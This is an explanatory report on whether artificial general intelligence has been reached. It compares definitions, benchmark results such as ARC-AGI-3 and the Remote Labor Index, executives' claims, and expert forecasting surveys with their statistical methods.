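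For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline is the median player among those who finished the level. At launch, The Decoder had described a tougher standard, the second-best of ten first-time players. The result therefore shows that Astra learns these games in fewer moves than an ordinary successful player, but not how it compares with the best players.

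Efficiency in moves is also different from efficiency in cost. One of Astra's runs on the standard setup cost $26,098, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. And no test of this kind accounts for the enormous amount of text used to train a model.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change but did not call the model AGI. It had said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. A high score is therefore only weak evidence for AGI, though a low score is good evidence against it. Contest entries support that reading. Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition without internet access, up from 24.03% for the best entry a year earlier, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen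 KI ARC Prize* (2026), a statement from the winning team. A small model trained from scratch, which presumably can do little else, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Replacing each test once machines pass it makes sense if the purpose is to find what people can still do better, even though it looks like unfairly raising the standard.

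### Do tests made for people work on machines?

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated. Someone who can solve hard calculus problems can almost certainly remember an address until the evening, so a test doesn't need to check both. GPT-5 got full marks for the first ability and zero for the second. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated "general intelligence" without drawing on research into human intelligence, where the term already has a definition. That definition depends on the correlation between people's abilities, which need not hold for machines.

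Testing every area separately, as both ten-part schemes do, is a partial answer, because it can reveal a missing ability without assuming that strength in one ability implies strength in others. But it can only reveal gaps that somebody thought to list. The lists come from studies of humans, so they would probably omit a weakness that no healthy adult has. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point. They accept that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

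Tools make the results harder to interpret. Burnell and colleagues note that a test of historical knowledge measures searching rather than memory if it allows web searches. They require at least that human participants get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and regard search as a workaround that hides unreliable recall, and very long working memory as a workaround for the lack of lasting storage. A system that saves an address in a file and looks it up later could therefore pass a memory test that allows tools and fail one that doesn't.

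The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 columns comes from the same disagreement. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with similar features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet responded that it is fair to use general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark.

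Human players can remember their reasoning between moves, so the higher scores, from models allowed to do the same, are arguably the fairer comparison with people. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models with one another, and ARC Prize now reports both scores. It seems right to treat custom software differently, because it can add the programmers' skill to the model's. In one experiment before launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built program around it and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder, so the first score mostly reflected the programmers' skill.

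All of these tests also leave out most physical ability, so a machine could get full marks on every one and still be unable to carry a sofa downstairs. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI," for machines that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Burnell and colleagues do list control of a body or robot, but only as one item under generation, and they leave touch and smell for later versions. The ARC-AGI games don't require a body.

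## Has AGI already been reached?

Several prominent people declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, and many researchers disagreed, but they rarely meant the same thing by the term. The best systems of late 2026 meet some of the looser definitions and fail every definition that clearly includes physical work. Nobody has run the tests needed to judge them against several other definitions.

### The argument in *Nature*

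The most careful case that AGI exists is a comment that the journal *Nature* published in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, wrote it at the University of California San Diego. Erika Johnson summarized it for the university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes its main passages. The argument runs roughly as follows:

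1. A system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." It needs ability in many fields and has to perform well in them.
2. Individual people have general intelligence, although they make mistakes and nobody masters every field. General intelligence therefore can't require perfection or universal mastery.
3. It doesn't require a humanlike mind or a body either. People would call an alien intelligent even if it could only talk to them by radio.
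4. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines the same way.
5. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converse and solve problems well enough, in enough fields, to pass.
6. Current AI therefore has general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence about performance into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, also from UC San Diego, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and Chen and colleagues said the best models had reached it too. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people make. Inc. Russia reported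 in November that a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which would make this tier look closer than it did in February.

The argument is probably weakest where it moves from the tasks "a human" can do to the abilities of an individual person. Suppose a florist can't write software, read a brain scan or translate Korean. She can't do most of the cognitive tasks that people do, but she clearly has general intelligence, presumably because she could learn many of them. If so, a fair comparison has to include learning as well as exam results. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a related mistake, moving from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if they meant the same thing.

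Daniel Story, a philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, argues that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether AGI needs a body. They call this requirement an "anthropocentric bias," but their own definition uses humans as the yardstick, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. The alien on the radio might therefore be intelligent without being an AGI. Story has a point, but the definition requires only "almost all" human cognitive tasks, so a system might meet it without doing the ones that involve a body.

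Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, rejected judging intelligence by behavior alone. A big enough look-up table, with a good reply stored for every possible message, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin added that treating people and machines differently isn't bias, because how something produces its answers is relevant evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* similarly attributes claims of AGI to confusion about what good performance shows.

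These are serious objections to calling a machine intelligent, but they matter less for AGI, because most researchers define it by what a system can do. A machine that could do an accountant's job would put accountants out of work even if it only looked up stored answers.

### What the executives meant

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how soon AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman admitted this was perhaps a "ridiculous definition" of AGI, according to the transcript in *Nvidia CEO declares we've achieved AGI*. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

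*Jensen Huang Says AGI Is Here and It Can Run Companies Too*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that when Huang was asked whether he really believed an AI could run a billion-dollar company, he said it was possible and added, "You said billion, and you didn't say forever." By that standard, a company that reached a billion dollars and collapsed a month later would count. Huang also did not claim that an AI had already built such a company, only that one could. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, observed that recent research papers had reached the opposite conclusion to Huang's about AGI.

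Huang said "AGI has arrived" in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made his own declaration of AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Both help run companies that profit from excitement about AI, which is another reason to want a definition or a test from them.

The AGI Society, which has its own journal and conference, also distinguishes what a company's systems can do together from what any one of them can do. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then helped to check it. The proof is therefore impressive evidence about OpenAI's technology but weaker evidence that Astra itself is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the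 AGI era* reports that outside researchers also warned that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization, or careful tuning of its instructions.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have both said that the world is already in "the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The term usually means a period when technology advances too fast to predict. Their claim is about the pace of progress, so someone could accept it without thinking that any existing system is AGI.

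### Where the newest systems still fall short

People who deny that AGI has arrived often point out that models stop learning once they are in use. Developers train a model before release and then fix its parameters, so conversations with users don't change them. In 2025, a panel of 24 researchers led by Francesca Rossi listed the inability to learn continuously among the main shortcomings of AI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In 2026, the philosopher Elisa Freschi replied to the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues, objecting that models need vastly more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues had compared this to chess, where a master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. The comparison answers Freschi's objection reasonably well, but it doesn't address models' inability to keep learning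 after release.

The newest systems have partly worked around this. A model can take in only so much text at once, and OpenAI's coding tool used to summarize a long session whenever space ran out, which could lose details such as why a repair had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added notes that the model keeps throughout the session and a way to search the earlier parts. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results show that it can also learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical successful player. But notes preserve facts better than skills. Over six months, an employee learns things about her job that she couldn't write down, and there is little public evidence that a released model steadily improves in that way.

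Robots still can't do most of the manual work that people do, so AI doesn't yet meet definitions of AGI that include physical work. AGI Society found evaluations of Astra in areas from browsing to cybersecurity, but none of those areas are physical. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics group at Brown University, grants that language models are astonishingly fluent but doubts that fluency amounts to intelligence. Chen and colleagues reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that his disability did not diminish his intelligence. That is a fair point about intelligence, but it doesn't address definitions of AGI that include physical work.

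Critics also doubt that AI can handle long, unfamiliar work alone. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to set new goals when circumstances change and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues answer that a system could be intelligent without any goals of its own, like an oracle that only answers questions. That might be true of intelligence, but OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and a business using an oracle-like system would still need an employee who knows what to ask it.

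Astra's scores suggest it often fails at this kind of work. AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Such percentages are hard to relate to a real job, so a test built from work that clients paid for is more informative.

### How much paid work can AI complete?

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) measures how often AI can complete a whole freelance project well enough for the client to accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. The index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The index excludes physical work and projects that require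 talking with the client or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In the latest results, from July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about one project in six, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

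Some of that increase came from better conditions rather than better models. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, while in July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose maker charges more. The July agents also had up to 24 hours, a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. These conditions seem fair, since a company using AI for real work would provide much the same, but they make the sixfold increase a poor measure of how much the models improved.

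The failures are often easy for a professional to spot. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5's version had crude, rounded prongs. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. An automated grader would have missed many such problems. The Center for AI Safety's grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted.

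AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so the results don't support the idea that AI fails because projects are long. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but can finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours. They seem to struggle with the variety of the work, including the many programs and file types it involves.

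An automation rate of 15.8% doesn't refute the *Nature* argument. Priya the florist would score close to zero, because she can't animate an advertisement or draw a floor plan. Few people could do even a sixth of these projects to a professional standard. Because the index compares one system with hundreds of specialists, it is much more relevant to definitions based on work, such as the one in OpenAI's charter.

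A high score wouldn't prove that AI could take over whole jobs, either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. An architect also has to find out what the client wants and respond when that changes. The July results also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher, perhaps much higher.

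### What researchers think

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether AGI already existed, and 23 (22.3%) said yes. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was first trained for. Most respondents did not say that AGI exists, even though this definition leaves out physical work and doesn't require the system to be cheap or to work without supervision.

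Cybernews ran the survey online from October 1 to 9. All the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, and about 44% were from Europe. Playtech doesn't report how Cybernews found them or how many people declined to answer. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be between about 15% and 31%. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to respond, so the survey is good evidence that researchers disagree, but it doesn't reliably measure how many are on each side.

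A slim majority, 52.4%, said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. The 22.3% who said that AGI exists could all belong to the last two groups, so the results are consistent. The share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6% for superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

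### A verdict for each definition

The verdicts below apply to the best publicly known systems of late 2026. "Untested" means nobody seems to have published the test the definition requires.

| Definition | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* comment | Met | The best models match an individual person in most intellectual fields |
| Fridman's billion-dollar company | Untested | Huang called it possible, which is not a demonstration |
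| OpenAI's charter | Not met | Much valuable work is physical, and AI fails at many remote projects too |
| HLMI | Not met | "Every task" includes physical ones |
| Full automation of labor | Not met | Many occupations, such as nursing, still need people |
| LEAP | Not met | AI still falls short of professionals in fields such as architecture and animation |
| Metaculus, general AI | Not met | No single system has built the model car and passed the other tests |
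| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Untested | Nobody seems to have given one system all four tests |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Untested | It has no agreed list of tasks |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not met | Legg himself still expects it in the future |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Untested | Nobody seems to have scored a 2026 model |
| Burnell and colleagues | Untested | The private tests it needs are not ready |
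| ARC Prize | Untested | Its games cover few of the skills that people can learn |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar | Not met | Professionals still beat AI at most RLI projects |

The Competent level is probably the most likely of these to change to "met" if someone ran a proper test. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated that year's language models one level lower, at Emerging. Benchmark scores have risen since then, but *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) warns against inferring too much from them, because existing benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence needs.

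The conclusion that AI doesn't yet meet the test in OpenAI's charter assumes that physical work counts. If only computer work counted, and the newest models had improved enormously since July, AI might be close to meeting it. Legg's minimal AGI is a lower bar, but he evidently doesn't think AI has reached it, since in November he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 65%, up from 50%, according to Inc. Russia.

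### Should people stop using the term?

If the same machine can be said both to have reached AGI and not to have reached it, the term may not be worth keeping. *Turing cycles* concludes that the *Nature* argument is less of a problem than the question it tries to answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees AI's abilities as rising continuously, with no single threshold for AGI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a very high threshold that includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. *AI interview*, a collection of remarks by AI leaders, attributes part of their disagreement over when AGI will arrive to this difference. If they dropped the term and forecast particular abilities, they might find that they disagree less.

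The usual reply is that laws, contracts and forecasts need a threshold, because a forecaster can't give a date for a continuous rise and a regulator has to know which systems a rule covers. But a threshold is useful only if people can tell when a system has crossed it, and the term "AGI" alone doesn't let them do that. Bloomberg Law has described how vague definitions of the term already complicate regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. If a law required inspections "once a company develops AGI," the company and its regulator could spend years in court arguing over the definitions in the table above. Inspectors could more easily apply a law that named an ability they can test for, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help.

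OpenAI and Microsoft replaced AGI as a trigger in their contract with calendar dates. Forecasters have mostly kept the word, but their questions depend on the conditions attached to it. Metaculus's question about general AI, for example, requires a system that can assemble a model car, among other things, and the forecasts would be the same if the question had a different name. The term is still useful in conversation for the broad range of abilities that these definitions are meant to capture, as long as anyone who announces that AGI has arrived says which definition they mean.

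## When do surveyed experts expect AGI, and why do their answers differ by decades?

In the main surveys of AI experts, the date by which AGI, or something close to it, has an even chance of arriving ranges from the early 2040s to the late 2050s. But one of those surveys also included a very similar question for the same kind of researchers, and their answers point to 2098. Some of this spread comes from differences in definitions and in how organizers ask the question. Experts also disagree about how AI will develop, especially once it can do research.

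### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some of them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and others when machines will be able to do every job better and more cheaply (full automation of labor). The table shows the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined answers.

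| Date of survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three surveys, and Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, gives those for the fourth. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which first announced the 2022 result, gave 2059 for HLMI, one year earlier than the date in the later paper.

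The dates are fairly comparable because almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier between mid-2022 and the end of 2024.

Most of that change happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also invited authors from six conferences and journals in 2023, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, so the change looks real. It was much larger than the change in forecasts for specific tasks. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of the reason is that a task people expected in eight years can't come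 thirteen years closer. But the difference may also mean that the HLMI date depends a lot on the general mood about AI.

The dates for full automation have been less steady. They moved 28 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey, so a change of a decade or two in that column doesn't mean much.

For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the responses, so the respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any other model from 2025 or 2026. The 2042 date is therefore good evidence of what researchers thought at the end of 2024, but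 a survey with the same design today would probably give an earlier date.

### How thousands of answers become one date

The published year may not be one that many respondents would give. AI Impacts calculates it from answers to two forms of the question, which it assigns at random. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

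The two forms produce different forecasts, though they should produce the same one. Adamczewski (2024) went back to the individual answers from the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In the table below, 15% of respondents answered at or below the low figure, and 15% answered at or above the high figure.

| Question in 2023 | Low answer | Median | High answer |
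|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Years until a 50% chance of full automation | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of full automation within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The median respondent asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent asked to name a probability gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years, and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues found a similar difference after fitting curves to the answers, with HLMI reaching a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) among respondents who named a year and after 34 years (2057) among those who named a probability.

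Because AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, the difference must come from the wording. Asking people to name the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely may push them to imagine that it will happen, while people asked for a probability can write a low number. Neither form is obviously more trustworthy, and the published dates combine answers to both.

To combine them, AI Impacts first turns each person's three answers into a smooth curve that rises from 0% toward 100% over time. It then averages the curves:

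F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI will be feasible by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year when the average, F(t), reaches 50%. If three researchers give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible by 2047, the average is 50% and the published date is 2047, although only one of the three gave it a 50% chance by then.

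Averaging the years directly would not work, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, while the median was 20.

When probabilities are averaged, a confident minority can move the result a lot. If three researchers give 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% but the median is 10%. For later dates, a few firm skeptics hold the average down even when most respondents are nearly certain. In Adamczewski's version of the original calculation, the curve for full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

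Adamczewski instead took the median probability for each year and combined the HLMI and full automation answers into one forecast, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He also replaced the original curve, a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't always match a respondent's three answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Changing the curve barely affected the overall result.

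The 2073 date is another reasonable answer from the same data, not a correction of 2047, because Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that the two questions belong together and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. Adamczewski also found that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the full automation date, which makes researchers' expectations look earlier and more settled than they were.

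Grace and colleagues' third method was to ask researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. If someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks it came half the way in that time, the same pace would put human-level performance ten years away. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042, which is close to the HLMI date. But this method ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time, while HLMI requires human-level performance in all of them.

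### Why does full automation come 56 years after HLMI?

The two milestones are almost the same in principle, but the 2024 survey's forecasts were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, and the gaps in earlier surveys were even larger. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 edition "a very large survey full of contradictions."

However, the contradictory dates came from different groups of people. AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about full automation, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Because the groups were similar, the gap probably comes from the difference in the questions.

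*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, gives the gap as an example of a framing effect, in which different wordings of a question produce different answers. However, it describes HLMI as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human," a definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. That definition would naturally lead to a gap, because machines would master most jobs before all of them, but AI Impacts asked about every task.

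The order of the questions may explain the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and say when that would happen. Somebody who has just imagined a robot looking after a room of toddlers will probably give a later date than somebody who has only read the words "every task."

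Grace and colleagues mention the order as a possible cause, along with the fact that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. That assumption could bring the HLMI date forward a little, but probably not by half a century unless respondents thought such a disruption was very likely. Portfolio reports that the cause was still unclear after the 2024 survey. AI Impacts could test whether the order matters by first asking the HLMI group about the same occupations.

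If the order is responsible, it isn't clear which date is better. The people who thought about hard cases may have given more realistic answers, or they may have given too much weight to the hardest job they could imagine. They also disagreed strongly. Adamczewski found that the probabilities they gave for full automation by 2080 and by 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. The 2116 date from that survey is therefore more like a midpoint between two camps than a date many researchers believe in.

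Median answers to the full automation question have still fallen. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100 years.

### LEAP's forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its experts and superforecasters about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its definition required a system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

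According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050," but the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. To remove that assumption, multiply by the 80%:

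Chance by a given year = 0.8 × chance by that year if AGI arrives before 2100

This gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so the date is roughly 2057. The date is approximate because the calculation assumes the chance rises steadily between those years and combines median answers as if one person had given them. The same adjustment would also move the superforecasters' 2047 date later.

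LEAP's date is about 15 years later than the latest HLMI date, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet in most ways. It leaves out physical work and allows the machine to be expensive, but it compares the machine with very good professionals. LEAP's panelists had also seen over a year more of AI progress. If definitions were the main cause of disagreement, LEAP should have the earlier date.

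Some of the difference probably comes from the statistics. The table compares LEAP's forecast with two versions of the 2023 AI Impacts forecast.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and full automation combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| LEAP, AGI | 2039 | About 2057 | 2100 |

LEAP's forecast reaches a 20% probability later than the HLMI forecast but 80% earlier. Adamczewski found the same pattern when comparing medians with means, and LEAP reports medians while AI Impacts uses means. The three forecasts are quite similar near the end of the century, so the choice of method matters most for the early dates, which tend to get the most attention.

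The progress of 2025 and early 2026 seems to have changed the panelists' expectations only moderately. LEAP asked them in summer 2025 and again in this survey to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panelists gave these answers months before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

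### What counts as an answer?

LEAP asked its panelists for the chance that more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and when, so they had to predict one another's opinions. If AGI arrived in 2045 but most panelists didn't agree that it had until 2049, the correct answer would be 2049. Panelists could also declare AGI too early because a new model impressed them. A delay seems more likely, since a single occupation that AI can't yet do is enough to fail the definition, so the forecast dates may be somewhat later than when the panelists themselves expect AGI.

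Critics found a more serious problem with how the institute reported another LEAP question, about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI in 2030 was closest to a "rapid" scenario. The institute's report originally presented the 23% as the probability of that scenario. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording after criticism, in which a commenter called titotal seems to have played an important part.

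The two meanings can give very different numbers. If Omar is certain that 23 of 100 panelists will choose the rapid scenario and 77 a slower one, his answer is 23%, even though he thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

### Who answers the survey

The October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers produced much earlier dates than LEAP. Besides the 22.3% who said AGI already existed, 24.3% thought it could appear within two years and 19.4% thought it would take three to five years, according to Playtech. These three groups make up 66% of respondents, and only 3.9% said AGI was impossible. The median answer therefore falls in the three-to-five-year group, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

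Cybernews defined AGI more loosely than LEAP, which probably explains a good part of the difference. A system could do a wide range of intellectual tasks well and still fail in some of the occupations that LEAP's definition covers. Saying that AGI could appear within two years is also a weaker claim than giving it a 50% chance. Cybernews also had a small sample.

People who work at AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with US adults. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

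Anthropic's employees may know more about where the technology is going, but people who expect dramatic progress are also more likely to take a job there, and many employees would profit from that progress. Answers about respondents' own work are even harder to interpret, because AI can take over much more of a programmer's job than a plumber's. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

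Staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences it samples from. This would tend to make the survey's dates later. But the RAND review warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

The 10% response rate is also a concern, since people who answer might have unusual views. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, which is reassuring, but respondents could still hold different opinions from non-respondents in the same group. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Forecasts also varied with background in the first three surveys, where researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly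 sooner than those with degrees from North America.

Expertise in AI made little difference to LEAP's results. Superforecasters, selected for their accuracy rather than their knowledge of AI, gave a date only three years earlier than the experts did. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies.

### What do experts really disagree about?

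Experts' forecasts differ widely even when they answer the same question. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of the AI Impacts respondents gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Different readings of the question are unlikely to fully explain a disagreement that large.

Experts also disagree about more precisely defined events. The RAND review describes a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. They clearly disagreed about what AI could do, not about the meaning of "AGI." The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, has probably settled the question.

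Experts seem to disagree less about the next few years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted 2025 results about equally well, which suggests that their long-term disagreement doesn't come from one group misjudging short-term progress.

The 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen next. AGI could follow soon after if these autonomous developers rapidly solve the remaining problems, but it could take decades if experiments, computing power or a lack of real-world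 data hold them back.

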